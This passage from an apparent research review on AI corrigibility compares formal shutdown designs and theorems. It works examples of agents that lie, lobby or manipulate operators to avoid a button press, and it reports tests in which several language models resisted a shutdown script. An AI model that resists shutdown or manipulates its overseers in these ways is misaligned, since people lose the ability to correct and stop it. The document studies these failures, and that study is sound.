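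The reply doesn't fit the agent in Theorem 3, which adds up the safety scores of all future rounds. Suppose people will shut the agent down today unless it falsely tells them it has repaired a fault, and they won't raise the matter again. The lie lowers today's score by 24. U1 is 0 whenever the agent makes none of its three moves, which presumably includes every round after shutdown, so an agent that is running and waiting scores 19 more per round than one that is off. With a discount factor of 0.9, two more rounds add 17.1 + 15.4 = 32.5, which is more than the 24 lost by lying. The agent therefore lies to prevent the button press, which breaks condition 2.

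The theorem excludes this case because 0.9 is far above the permitted discount factor. The example shows that the limit reflects a real problem with the design, not just a cautious proof. Nayebi could let the agent keep earning U1 after shutdown, but future task rewards could still outweigh an immediate low-impact penalty of 1.1. He could also have the agent choose each action by that step's safety scores alone, as his reply suggests. That would be a different agent, and its designers would need to keep it myopic. Holtman doubted this was possible for agents that modify themselves.

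### How the error bound grows

For T rounds, the bound is

P(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4 ε_model / (1 − γ)) × C_Δ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

C_Δ is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε0) over the three margins. The bound is proportional to the errors, but its last bracket grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nayebi's forum post describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially, which is true only with respect to the errors. The exponential growth arises because discounting gives late rounds little weight, so an agent can fail in a late round and still have a nearly optimal total.

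If γ is 0.05, the bracket is 421 for three rounds and about 540 billion for ten. Over ten rounds, the bound falls below 100% only if the combined errors are less than about two trillionths, divided by C_Δ. If both errors are exactly zero, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

One of the two further parts of Theorem 3 tracks the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent avoids the listed failures, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ² / 2T). Even for λ close to 1, this bound is about 95% after ten rounds and 99.5% after a hundred. The derivation also assumes that no action raises the meter more, on average, than doing nothing would. The agent's score does not depend on the meter, so this is assumed rather than proved.

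The other part concerns net human benefit, meaning that people do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down immediately. Nayebi shows that this is independent of corrigibility. If the human always approves and the action is worth −2, an agent that waits for permission still does harm. For a single round, he derives a net benefit by assuming that the human presses OFF whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown has a value of at least zero. For many rounds, the guarantee requires the worst expected task reward to be at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the reward must be the highest possible in every round, and the permitted error is zero.

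### Agents that create other agents

In the longer game, the agent can start a new agent with an action called spawn. Nayebi defines spawn so that every new agent inherits the five objectives, which builds condition 4 into the model. Theorem 3 doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass the objectives on if it could do otherwise. The theorem's list of failures also covers only the original agent, so if the objectives are learned imperfectly, the bound leaves out each new agent's own chance of failure.

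Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite the objectives. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some arbitrary computer program finishes running. A general test for misbehaviour would reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

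As a practical alternative, Nayebi proposes auditing agents over a limited number of steps. He claims that a fast randomised test can identify agents with no chance of breaking the rules within those steps, while protecting private data. The test in his proof runs repeated simulations, adds noise for privacy and passes the agent if the average failure rate is below 25%. An agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs would usually pass, so passing doesn't show that an agent has no chance of breaking them.

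### The five conditions beside the theorems

The table sets Nayebi's paraphrase of each condition beside what he shows. It assumes that his inequalities hold.

| Condition in Nayebi's paraphrase | Proved | Built in by definition or assumed | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent willingly shuts down if someone presses the button | It waits for the human's reply | An OFF reply shuts it down | A switch that works |
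| 2. It must not stop people from pressing the button | It doesn't bypass the human in a single round | Waiting never damages the switch | Measures that detect persuasion |
| 3. It must not seek to press the button or cause a press | It doesn't choose OFF itself in a single round | A true message with no impact exists | Measures that detect persuasion |
| 4. Its sub-agents and successors must respect shutdown commands | Nothing | Every new agent inherits the objectives | Making sure that real copies do so |
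| 5. Otherwise, it maximises the normal goal | It maximises U5 after satisfying the other four objectives | The first four objectives take priority | A task reward worth pursuing |

For condition 5, the agent may have little left to maximise. Nayebi notes that if only one message has the least impact, the agent has to send it.

### How the claim changed

In July 2025, Nayebi called the design the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. He listed ways to estimate each objective for current language models, such as fact-checking against retrieved documents for truthfulness and ordinary human-feedback training for the task reward. In the abstract of the November revision, he instead claimed "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which is a bolder claim but is limited to that game.

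The workshop version keeps the new wording and the claim to meet all five conditions, but drops the list of methods for language models. In it, Nayebi acknowledges that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". He reports no simulation or experiment in either version.

The forum post also claims the first general guarantee of corrigibility over many steps, whether the agent sees all of its world or only part of it. In 2019, Holtman had published proofs of conditions 1 and 5 over many steps for an agent that sees all of its world, but Nayebi's references don't include his papers.

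## Theorems and tests from other authors

Carey and Everitt cite Holtman's paper as one of several versions of utility indifference, which they conclude does not fully produce corrigible behaviour. In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that useful agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Neither work analyses Holtman's correction function, f_c, so working out what the results imply for his agent takes some extra steps.

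### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown problem as a chain of five variables, in which each influences the next:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first decision. H is the person's request, where H = 0 means "shut down". D2 is the agent's second decision, and S records whether the agent and all its sub-agents have actually shut down, where S = 0 means they have. U is the person's utility, with zero as a neutral level. The three-step model of 2015 scores only the agent's goals and does not include U. Separating D2 from S also covers the case of an agent that decides to shut down but can't because it has already built machines that won't stop.

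Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window if the user does ask.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience.** If the person requests shutdown, the agent and its sub-agents shut down with probability 1. This has to hold even in situations where the person would never actually make the request.
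- **Vigilance.** The person requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it. The agent has to ensure this.
- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least zero.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself indispensable. If it had taken over a hospital's power supply, for example, a vigilant person might never dare to switch it off.

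Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown instructable agent gives people an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent stops. People therefore do at least as well as they would by always shutting the agent down, and caution guarantees that always shutting it down has an expected utility of at least zero.

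They also settle a conjecture about non-obstruction, an idea from Alex Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if they came to want something else and changed their requests accordingly. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every such change that preserves vigilance. This explains why obedience has to cover requests that never occur. A chatbot could distort its user's requests, work out what the user really wanted, and do that instead. It would shut down at the right times, but it would fail a user who simply wanted it to obey.

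### How this differs from the five conditions

Obedience corresponds to condition 1 and, because S includes sub-agents, to much of condition 4. Nothing in the definition corresponds to condition 5. An agent that switches itself off as soon as it starts never does any work, but it is shutdown instructable if switching off does no harm.

An agent can also meet the five conditions without being shutdown instructable, which requires it to ensure vigilance. Suppose an operator falls asleep while things are going wrong at the car factory. An agent with no incentive to influence the button can leave the operator asleep, since none of the five conditions requires it to make sure that people press the button when they should.

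The 2015 conditions are about incentives, whereas Carey and Everitt define instructability by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. They consider their version easier to test, because testers don't have to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. But an agent that fails their test hasn't necessarily broken any of the five conditions.

### Their verdict on utility indifference

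Carey and Everitt write that no algorithm so far satisfies all of the 2015 criteria. They quote the four-part description of corrigibility, not the five conditions. They write that a utility-indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment it needs only for shutdown, to make sure people give it the right instruction, or to avoid building sub-agents that nobody can correct.

They cite the 2015 paper, not Holtman's, for these failures. His penalty g_c partly addresses the first and third. His design doesn't address the second, but none of the five conditions requires it to.

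The algorithm that they analyse also uses the 2015 correction function. (The last line of the printed algorithm has the normal reward where the shutdown reward belongs, but the proof uses the right one.) They prove that it produces a weak form of instructability, in which the agent obeys every request that actually occurs, under four assumptions:

- Pursuing the normal goal leaves people vigilant.
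- Pursuing the normal goal leaves the agent able to shut down.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that people will request shutdown and some chance that they won't.
- Shutting down does no harm in expectation.

The first two assumptions cover most of what people want from a corrigible agent, but the correction function guarantees neither. Holtman's theorem for condition 1 is stronger in one respect, because it also covers states of the world that never arise. The theorem still doesn't guarantee full obedience if the agent has built something it can't stop.

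### An operator who fails to ask

In one of their counterexamples, an AI system can manipulate its operator, who has a 50% chance of wanting it shut down. If the system leaves the operator alone, the operator requests shutdown exactly when they want it. If the system manipulates the operator, an operator who wants shutdown fails to request it half the time.

The system's normal goal gives it 1 for staying on, plus a small bonus for manipulating the operator, say 0.1. The shutdown goal penalises it for staying on. For the operator, shutdown is worth 0. Carey and Everitt print −4 as the operator's value when the system runs against the operator's wishes, but this doesn't fit the total they report. Their total does follow if an unwanted run is worth −3 and a wanted run is worth 1, so the sums below use those values.

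1. The system chooses its first action by what the normal goal would bring if no request came. Manipulating brings 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and leaving the operator alone brings 1, so it manipulates.
2. With probability 0.5, the operator wants the system on. No request comes, the system runs, and the operator gets 1.
3. With probability 0.25, the operator wants it off and says so. The system shuts down, and the operator gets 0.
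4. With probability 0.25, the operator wants it off but fails to ask. The system runs, and the operator gets −3.

The operator's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25. It would have been 0.5 without manipulation, and 0 if the operator had shut the system down at the start. The system obeys every request it receives, and shutting it down does no harm, so the unmet requirement is vigilance.

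Holtman's f_c doesn't change the result. After a request, the agent still receives the value it would have earned under the normal goal, so manipulating the operator is worth 1.1 and leaving the operator alone is worth 1, as before. Holtman's g_c doesn't help either, because an agent with the shutdown goal could switch off just as easily whether or not it had manipulated the operator.

The example depends on the bonus. If manipulation subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, both the 2015 agent and the f_c agent would leave the operator alone. Holtman ruled out the bonus by assuming that R_N contains no incentive to manipulate the button. The counterexample therefore contradicts his unqualified statement that the agent meets all the conditions, but not the version that includes his assumptions. That assumption may be hard to satisfy, though. A chat bot rewarded for conversation has a reason to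 charm its users whether or not anyone can shut it down, and charmed users may be slower to press the button.

Carey and Everitt applied the same example to causal indifference, in which the agent weighs both goals as if something outside its control had set the request. This agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building sub-agents that can't be corrected, but it still manipulates the operator. A third kind of agent, which tries to learn what people want from their requests, fails a separate example because it misjudges how its manipulation distorts those requests.

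Carey and Everitt's remedy is to have the agent maximise a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. The agent then meets all three requirements by construction, provided some course of action does. But vigilance and caution are defined by people's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. They hope people can approximate the two requirements by other means, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan.

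### Thornley's First Theorem

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than those of 2015, because he doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else about the future, so manipulation is free. The theorem has six premises:

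1. **Option Set Independence.** Which of two prospects the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would do next after each action, and judges the action by that.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
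5. **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets all six premises will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the future it predicts without one, and to cause the press if it prefers the future it predicts after one. In outline, the proof uses the third and fourth premises to show that the agent doesn't mind how it reached either future, so its three options differ only in the odds of each. It then uses the sixth to show that the agent picks the option with the best odds of the future it prefers.

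Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject Option Set Independence, Transitivity or Backward Induction, but he doesn't dispute them himself. He focuses on the difference between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone has made a request. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when asked.

Holtman's agent has preferences of this kind, because pressing the button switches it from R_N to R_S. That is enough for condition 1 but not for condition 2, since without f_c the factory agent obeys the button but still lobbies against anyone pressing it.

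### The Second and Third Theorems

The First Theorem applies only to agents that prefer one of the two futures. Thornley uses the Second to argue that useful agents will often have such a preference. He keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two prospects and prefers a third to one of them, it must also prefer the third to the other.

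In his example, an agent has either a short life or a long one and discovers between zero and five facts in it. For lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. If it were indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, and also between that short life and a long life with four, it would have to be indifferent between the two long lives, but it prefers the one with four. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs.

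The Third Theorem drops the assumption that the agent can manipulate the button without giving anything up. Thornley uses a number, called utility, to measure how well the agent achieves its goal at each step. He adds two premises to Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under Pareto Indifference, the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utilities at every step and a press at the same time. Under Patience, it will accept less utility now in exchange for enough more later. Such an agent will sometimes give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will forgo the 50 to avoid being shut down before the second step.

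### Do the theorems apply to f_c?

Holtman's agent with f_c clearly meets five of the six premises of the First Theorem. It plans ahead and ranks every prospect by a single expected score, and f_c neither rewards nor penalises touching the button as such. The agent may not meet the sixth premise, Option Set Independence. Thornley judged that Armstrong's 2015 agent, which also has a correction term, violates this premise.

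Whether f_c violates the premise depends on how much detail a history includes. In one history, people press the button at once and the agent builds electric cars forever. In another, nobody presses it and the agent builds the same cars. In a working factory, the first is worth 100 + 100 = 200 and the second 100. In a factory with no petrol line, f_c is 100 − 100 = 0, so both are worth 100. If a history includes only the cars and the press, the agent's preference between the two changes with the available options, which violates the premise. If it also includes the state of the factory, as in Holtman's model, these are four different histories and there is no violation.

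As Holtman describes the agent, it meets all six premises, so the First Theorem applies to it. But the theorem implies manipulation only if the agent prefers one of the futures it predicts. In the factory, the futures with and without a button press are both worth 200, so the agent has no preference and the theorem implies nothing about what it will do.

The Second Theorem applies too, and the agent has many preferences about pressed and unpressed histories. It prefers a press followed by electric cars, worth 200, to no press followed by electric cars, worth 100. It never faces that choice, though, because without a press it would build petrol cars. Thornley says only that the two theorems together *suggest* that useful agents will often manipulate the button. f_c avoids this without contradicting either theorem, by equalising only the two futures that the agent expects.

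The two futures are worth the same to the agent only if the press itself doesn't affect what an agent with the normal goal could earn. Suppose people would destroy the petrol line three steps after a press that the agent ignored. An agent that ignored the press would then earn 20 + 18 + 16.2 from petrol cars and 72.9 from electric cars afterwards, or 127.1 in total. f_c raises the agent's total after a press to 127.1, but the agent expects 200 without a press, so it prefers that future. By the First Theorem, it will reliably prevent the press if it can do so without giving anything up. This is the incentive behind the lobbying in Holtman's 2020 runs in which people fought back. The theorem therefore refutes the claim to meet condition 2 in such worlds, but not in worlds where a press changes only the agent's goal.

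The Third Theorem doesn't cover the f_c agent if the utilities measure ordinary output, because the agent violates Pareto Indifference. Suppose two factories have built the same cars up to the same press, but one has just received a free machine that doubles petrol production. Continuing would be worth 400 in that factory and 200 in the other, and f_c credits the agent with those amounts, so the agent isn't indifferent between the two histories. The correction also changes the result for the agent that discovers facts. Suppose it could find 50 facts at the first step and 101 at the second, and that preventing the press takes up the whole first step. Without a correction, it expects 50 if it leaves the button alone and 101 if it prevents the press. With f_c, leaving the button alone is worth 50 + 101 = 151, so the agent leaves it alone.

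Nayebi's agent avoids the theorem's conclusion by violating its third premise, since the agent's objectives penalise bypassing the person or damaging the switch. Thornley doubts that people could rely on training to produce this aversion. An agent trained not to block the button in certain ways may learn to avoid only those ways, and high enough stakes may outweigh its aversion. Nayebi's weights are meant to make the aversion strong enough, but over many rounds his guarantee holds only for very impatient agents. Thornley found the same trade-off between patience and shutdown.

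### Giving the instruction priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved Thornley's result using a different assumption. They assume that the agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about the task don't depend on each other, so its utility is the sum of a score for each.

A small example shows why this fails. Suppose continuing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth a fixed amount. The agent ignores the shutdown command if that amount is below 10, and shuts down without being told if it is above 10. The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on the instruction. A finite bonus, such as 20 for shutting down when told to, would still fail if the task were worth 30. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the instruction needs lexical priority, meaning no amount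 of task reward can outweigh it. They add that this dependence on the instruction is hard to learn from data on people's preferences.

Their impossibility result doesn't apply to Holtman's design, where the value of shutting down already depends on whether the button has been pressed. His agent also doesn't need an infinite weight to obey, because R_S replaces R_N after the press, which leaves no task reward to compete with it.

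Lexical priority doesn't by itself remove the agent's reason to influence which instruction it receives. If obeying "shut down" and obeying "carry on" count equally at the top level, the task reward breaks the tie, and the agent prefers to be told "carry on". A designer would have to remove this preference separately, for example with a correction function. Benavoli and colleagues say that lexical priority solves the shutdown problem, but they use Thornley's three-part version, which leaves out condition 4.

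### Tests on language models

Other researchers have tested whether existing language models resist shutdown. In one test, which Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

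When the user's prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt.

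Thorstad points out that the test involved a single harmless task and resistance persisted mainly in one model. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

These experiments bear on conditions 1 and 2, since a model that rewrites the script both disobeys the shutdown and prevents it. But the researchers varied only what they told the models. They didn't give any model f_c or Nayebi's ranked objectives, so the results aren't evidence for or against either design.

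## Whether the five conditions were specified well enough

Each of the five conditions is a single sentence of ordinary English. Soares and colleagues called them intuitive and questioned how anyone could formalise them. Later authors had to decide what the conditions required, and whether an agent meets them can depend on that interpretation.

### What obedience may cost

Conditions 4 and 5 conflict if both are read strictly. The construction project is worth 100 under U_N if the machinery can be stopped and 100.01 if it can't. Condition 5 requires the agent to act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button, so the agent must leave the stop function out, but condition 4 requires it to put the stop function in. On these readings, no agent could meet all five conditions in a world where stop functions take any effort to build.

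When Soares and colleagues proved Theorem 6, they noted that acting precisely like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed directly conflicts with condition 4. Condition 5 begins with "otherwise", which suggests that the agent should maximise U_N only as far as the first four conditions allow. That would resolve the conflict, but someone would then have to decide how much normal work the agent should give up so that it can still be shut down. Soares and colleagues raised this question but did not answer it.

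The five conditions rule out obedience "at all costs". Suppose people are certain to press the button, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the machinery will fail to respond. The agent can do 100 units of normal work, and it can give up 1 unit to run a safety check that cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. An agent that puts obedience above everything else will keep running checks until it has used all 100 units, because some chance of failure always remains.

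A designer can avoid this by assigning a penalty to failure. With a penalty of 10,000 units, the first check reduces the expected penalty by 0.009 × 10,000 = 90 units, the second by 9 and the third by 0.9, so the agent runs only two checks. With a penalty of a million, it runs four. Both agents have an incentive to keep their machinery stoppable and otherwise maximise U_N. Condition 4 doesn't specify which penalty is right, or whether an agent that ran no checks would fail the condition.

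### Which goal the agent otherwise maximises

Holtman fills this gap with the penalty g_c. His equation for condition 5 therefore uses R'_N, which includes the penalty, instead of R_N. If condition 5 means R_N alone, his agent fails it whenever g_c changes what the agent does, for example when it gives up a petrol car to save the electric line.

There is a good case for his reading. Any agent that gives up normal work to meet condition 4 departs from U_N, so a reading that forbids all departures would rule out every solution in advance. The 2015 paper also describes U_N as a first attempt that people shouldn't trust, so it would be odd to insist that an agent follow it to the last hundredth of a unit. In the run with the failing electric line, the agent departed from U_N by a single car.

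One argument against it is that the equation would hold even if the penalty made the agent build nothing. Holtman therefore needs a separate limit on how far R'_N may depart from R_N, and he doesn't give one.

The departure can also be much larger than one car. In the factory that runs forever, petrol cars are worth 200 in total, while permanently losing the electric line carries a penalty of 100,000. The agent would keep the line working even if that took nine out of every ten petrol cars, reducing the value of its normal work from 200 to 20. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the line at once carries an expected penalty of 100, so the agent would give up nearly half of its lifetime earnings to remove that chance. This is close to the "at all costs" behaviour that Soares and colleagues warned about.

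A narrower objection is that "otherwise" came after four conditions in the 2015 list, whereas Holtman's agent saves the electric line to meet condition 6, which he added himself. The lost car is therefore not obviously acceptable under the original wording. Holtman could answer that condition 1 means little if the agent may let everything it needs for shutdown fall apart, but that isn't in the 2015 list either.

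The most workable reading of Condition 5 is that the agent should maximise R_N among the courses of action that meet the other conditions. Holtman's agent passes on this reading if meeting the other conditions means keeping its shutdown value at 5 or above with certainty, and it can do so. Condition 5 is then only as precise as the other conditions.

### What counts as an incentive

Under conditions 2 and 3, U "must not incentivize" preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. Taken literally, this allows indifference, since an agent that gains nothing by blocking the button has no incentive to block it. Soares and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they wrote that the agent may need to be indifferent to the press. But when they introduce the problem, they say that the utility function should *disincentivize* manipulating the programmers, which means the agent must do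 worse by interfering than by leaving the button alone.

The difference matters because an agent that is indifferent to the button may do anything to it. When touching the button did not affect car production in the simulations, Holtman's agent might leave it alone, press it or permanently disable it, depending on how it broke the tie. His tie-breaking rule does not depend on whether people can still use the button.

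It is also unclear whether conditions 2 and 3 cover incentives from the normal goal. Holtman designed f_c to cancel only the incentive that comes from the change of goal, which treats both conditions as being about that change. But their original wording refers to U, the whole combined utility function, which includes U_N. An agent that disables its button to build an extra tenth of a car has an incentive under U to disable it, even if that incentive comes from the normal goal.

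The table shows whether the agent with f_c meets conditions 2 and 3. The first three columns of results describe what pressing or disabling the button does to production in that step. In the last column, people attack the factory if the agent ignores the press.

| Reading of conditions 2 and 3 | Loses a tenth of a car | No effect | Gains a tenth of a car | People would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
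| The change of goal creates no incentive to interfere | Meets both | Meets both | Meets both | Meets both |
| Interfering never brings a higher total | Meets both | Meets both | Fails both | Fails condition 2 |
| Interfering always brings a lower total | Meets both | Fails both | Fails both | Fails condition 2 |

The agent meets both conditions on all three readings only in the first column, which is why Holtman wants the button built so that touching it uses up resources. Even there, interfering is worse for the agent by only a tenth of a car. The strictest reading sets no minimum for this difference, so an agent that would interfere in exchange for two tenths of a car would still pass.

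Read literally, condition 5 requires the agent to act exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the press, so the agent will disable the button if U_N gives it a reason to. This reading therefore conflicts with conditions 2 and 3 as well as condition 4. Here too, "otherwise" suggests that the earlier conditions should take priority. The designer would then have to change how the agent behaves before the press, which f_c alone never does.

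### Preventing and causing a press

The verbs "prevent" and "cause" are no clearer than "incentivize". For their proofs, Soares and colleagues define one kind of manipulative action as an action that does worse under U_N than some alternative but makes a press less likely. They add that some actions of this kind are innocent. An agent might put extra effort into making a new sub-agent corrigible, and the programmers might press the button less readily because they now trust the agent more. Condition 2 presumably isn't meant to forbid preventing a press in this way, but its wording makes no exception.

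Condition 3 has the same problem with honest reports. Suppose the agent notices that its machinery is leaking gas, and knows that people will press the button if it tells them. Reporting the leak would cause a press, so if the agent must have no incentive to cause a press by any means, it must have no incentive to report the leak. But under the same paper's looser description, a corrigible agent should at least tell programmers when a safety measure breaks, and that warning could easily lead them to shut the agent down.

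One could try to save both conditions by reading them as limits on motive, so that the agent may do things that change the chance of a press, provided that it doesn't do them *because* they change it. This reading fits the examples. It also fits the f_c agent in worlds where the press changes only the agent's goal, since the agent would act the same way if its actions had no influence on the button. But it also excuses the agent that takes the button apart for its metal, because that agent isn't trying to lower the chance of a press, even though people still lose the button.

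Condition 2 also does not distinguish accidental presses, such as one caused by a falling rock, from deliberate presses by an operator. Holtman pointed out in 2021 that an agent might be safer if it somewhat resisted accidental presses.

### Lobbying for other reasons

Holtman's 2020 paper on repeated changes of goal includes an example of a factory where people fight back. Holtman considers the agent in this example less corrigible than people would ideally like, although it provably meets all six conditions. How to interpret the example depends on which of the readings above one accepts.

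The stakes are clearer in a variation where the factory runs forever, each act of lobbying delays the press by one full step, and lobbying works only before the press. If the agent ignored the press, people would destroy the petrol line three steps later. As in the simulations, the agent never ignores a press but plans as if it would.

1. After a press, f_c again brings the agent's total to 127.1, which is what an agent that ignored the press would earn.
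2. If the agent doesn't lobby, it earns 81.9 in the first five steps. It then makes petrol cars for one more step and the press comes. Measured from the start, its total is 161.3.
3. If it lobbies in the sixth step and every step after that, the press never comes. It makes nine petrol cars a step instead of ten, and its total is 81.9 + 106.3 = 188.2.

The agent therefore lobbies forever, and nobody ever changes its goal. The equation for condition 1 still holds, because the agent would switch to electric cars if anyone pressed the button. The equation for condition 5 also holds, because an agent with R'_N would lobby in the same way. The penalty g_c does not apply, because the electric line is in perfect order.

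Holtman argues that because his example agent meets the conditions, the list must leave something out. But the same facts also support the conclusion that the agent fails condition 2. Its own score is 26.9 units higher if it prevents the press, which is hard to see as anything but an incentive to prevent it. The agent satisfies all the conditions only on the narrow reading, which counts only incentives that come from the change of goal. On that reading, an agent can pass while keeping its original goal forever.

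In the same 2020 paper, Holtman also uses a simpler standard for his first simulated factory, defining a perfectly safe agent as one that never lobbies. The agent that people would attack fails this test without any argument about where its incentive comes from. But the definition works only because the simulated world has a single action called lobbying, and a real agent's conversations with people would have no such label.

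### Shutdown and sub-agents

Holtman slightly changed condition 1, which seems the most straightforward of the five. The 2015 version requires an incentive to shut down, while his requires an incentive towards "shutdown behavior, defined by the utility function" U_S. In the car factory, that behavior is building ten electric cars per step, so an agent can meet his version perfectly without ever stopping work.

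The change makes the condition more useful, since people may want to redirect a machine instead of switching it off. Soares and colleagues also relied on U_S to define shutdown. But the condition no longer sets a minimum for what counts as shutdown. If U_S doesn't cover the petrol-engine line, leaving it running is correct shutdown behaviour under condition 1, but under condition 4 the line is a sub-agent that doesn't obey a shutdown command.

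Condition 4 uses the word "sub-agent" without defining it. Holtman says that his agent need not perceive any logical difference between a machine it controls with digital commands and a person it controls with messages sent over the internet. If a sub-agent is any process the agent starts, a building contractor who accepts a job by email is one. The agent would then need an incentive to hire only contractors who stop work when someone presses the shutdown button.

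A narrower definition would cover only software that the agent writes or copies. This would exclude the contractor, but it would also let the agent hire people for work it may not build a machine to do. If condition 4 covers only successors with the same reward function, Holtman's agent meets it wherever assumption C1 holds. If the condition covers everything the agent starts, the engine line is enough for the agent to fail.

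The condition also doesn't specify whose command the sub-agent must obey. The second assembly line in Holtman's factory obeys the main agent and has no connection to the button, so it meets the condition only if the main agent's commands count, not just people's.

### Nayebi's wording

Nayebi introduces his version of the conditions as a paraphrase. He keeps the word "incentives" in the headings of conditions 2 and 3, but the rules he writes below them are that the agent must not stop people from pressing the button (condition 2) and must not seek to press it (condition 3). Condition 2 becomes a rule about conduct rather than incentives. An agent that would block the button if it could, but is locked in a room without tools, obeys this rule and breaks the 2015 condition. Soares and colleagues warned against building a system that wants to resist its creators but can't.

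A rule about conduct is easier to test, as Carey and Everitt argued for their own definitions, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do once its circumstances change.

For a game with many rounds, Nayebi replaces conditions 2 and 3 with a single requirement. The agent must never disable, hide or press the off switch, and its move must not raise the expected loss of human control above what it would be if the agent did nothing. He doesn't list talking somebody into pressing the switch among the forbidden actions, although his paraphrase of condition 3 forbids causing a press. He says truthfulness supports condition 3 by removing incentives to talk people into pressing OFF "for false reasons", which still allows an agent to talk them into it for true reasons. This may be sensible, as the gas leak shows, but it is a narrower condition than the one in the 2015 list.

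Nayebi's condition 4 is stricter than the 2015 original, which concerns what the agent has an incentive to build. He requires every sub-agent and successor to respect shutdown commands, so one faulty copy breaks the condition even if the agent did everything it could to prevent the fault. The multi-round definition also requires each new agent to leave the switch alone and pass the same rules on to the agents it creates.

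Condition 5 changes twice. In the paraphrase, an agent that is not shut down behaves as a normal maximiser of the *intended* utility function. The U_N of 2015 was untrusted, and people would have much less need of a shutdown button if it were what they intended. Later in the paper, Nayebi requires only that the agent maximise its task reward subject to the other conditions.

Nayebi's agent meets the later version more easily than the earlier one, because its low-impact penalty makes it give up tasks that a normal maximiser of the task reward would take on. So Nayebi and Holtman, with quite different designs, both need "otherwise" to mean that the agent may sacrifice normal work. Holtman allows sacrifices that keep shutdown workable, and Nayebi also allows them for truthfulness and low impact, which do not appear in any of the five conditions.

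### Does condition 3 matter?

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose breaking condition 3 by building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, and removing them when it completes a task. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and give the AI access in exchange for work.

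The arrangement also works as a tripwire. If people fear that the AI will learn to hack, they can make hacking the quickest way into the safe, so that an AI that acquires the skill will use it to switch itself off. Once the agent has shut down, it can't take any further action, whereas an agent that wants a thousand paperclips can keep recounting them in case it made a mistake.

Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent which wants its button pressed, but can't reach it, may do harm to get people to press it. Goldstein and Robinson separate the worry that this manipulation might hurt people from the worry that it might lead people to shut the AI down so often that it is useless. They see both as problems with the obstacles to shutdown rather than with the goal of shutdown. Suppose an AI is meant to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures to provoke its users into shutting it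 down. The users switch it off and change the arrangement before trying again. They might, for instance, give a misbehaving AI a slow shutdown, which cuts its computing power until it can barely run and can't speed up the process. Drawing the animals then becomes the better way to reach its goal.

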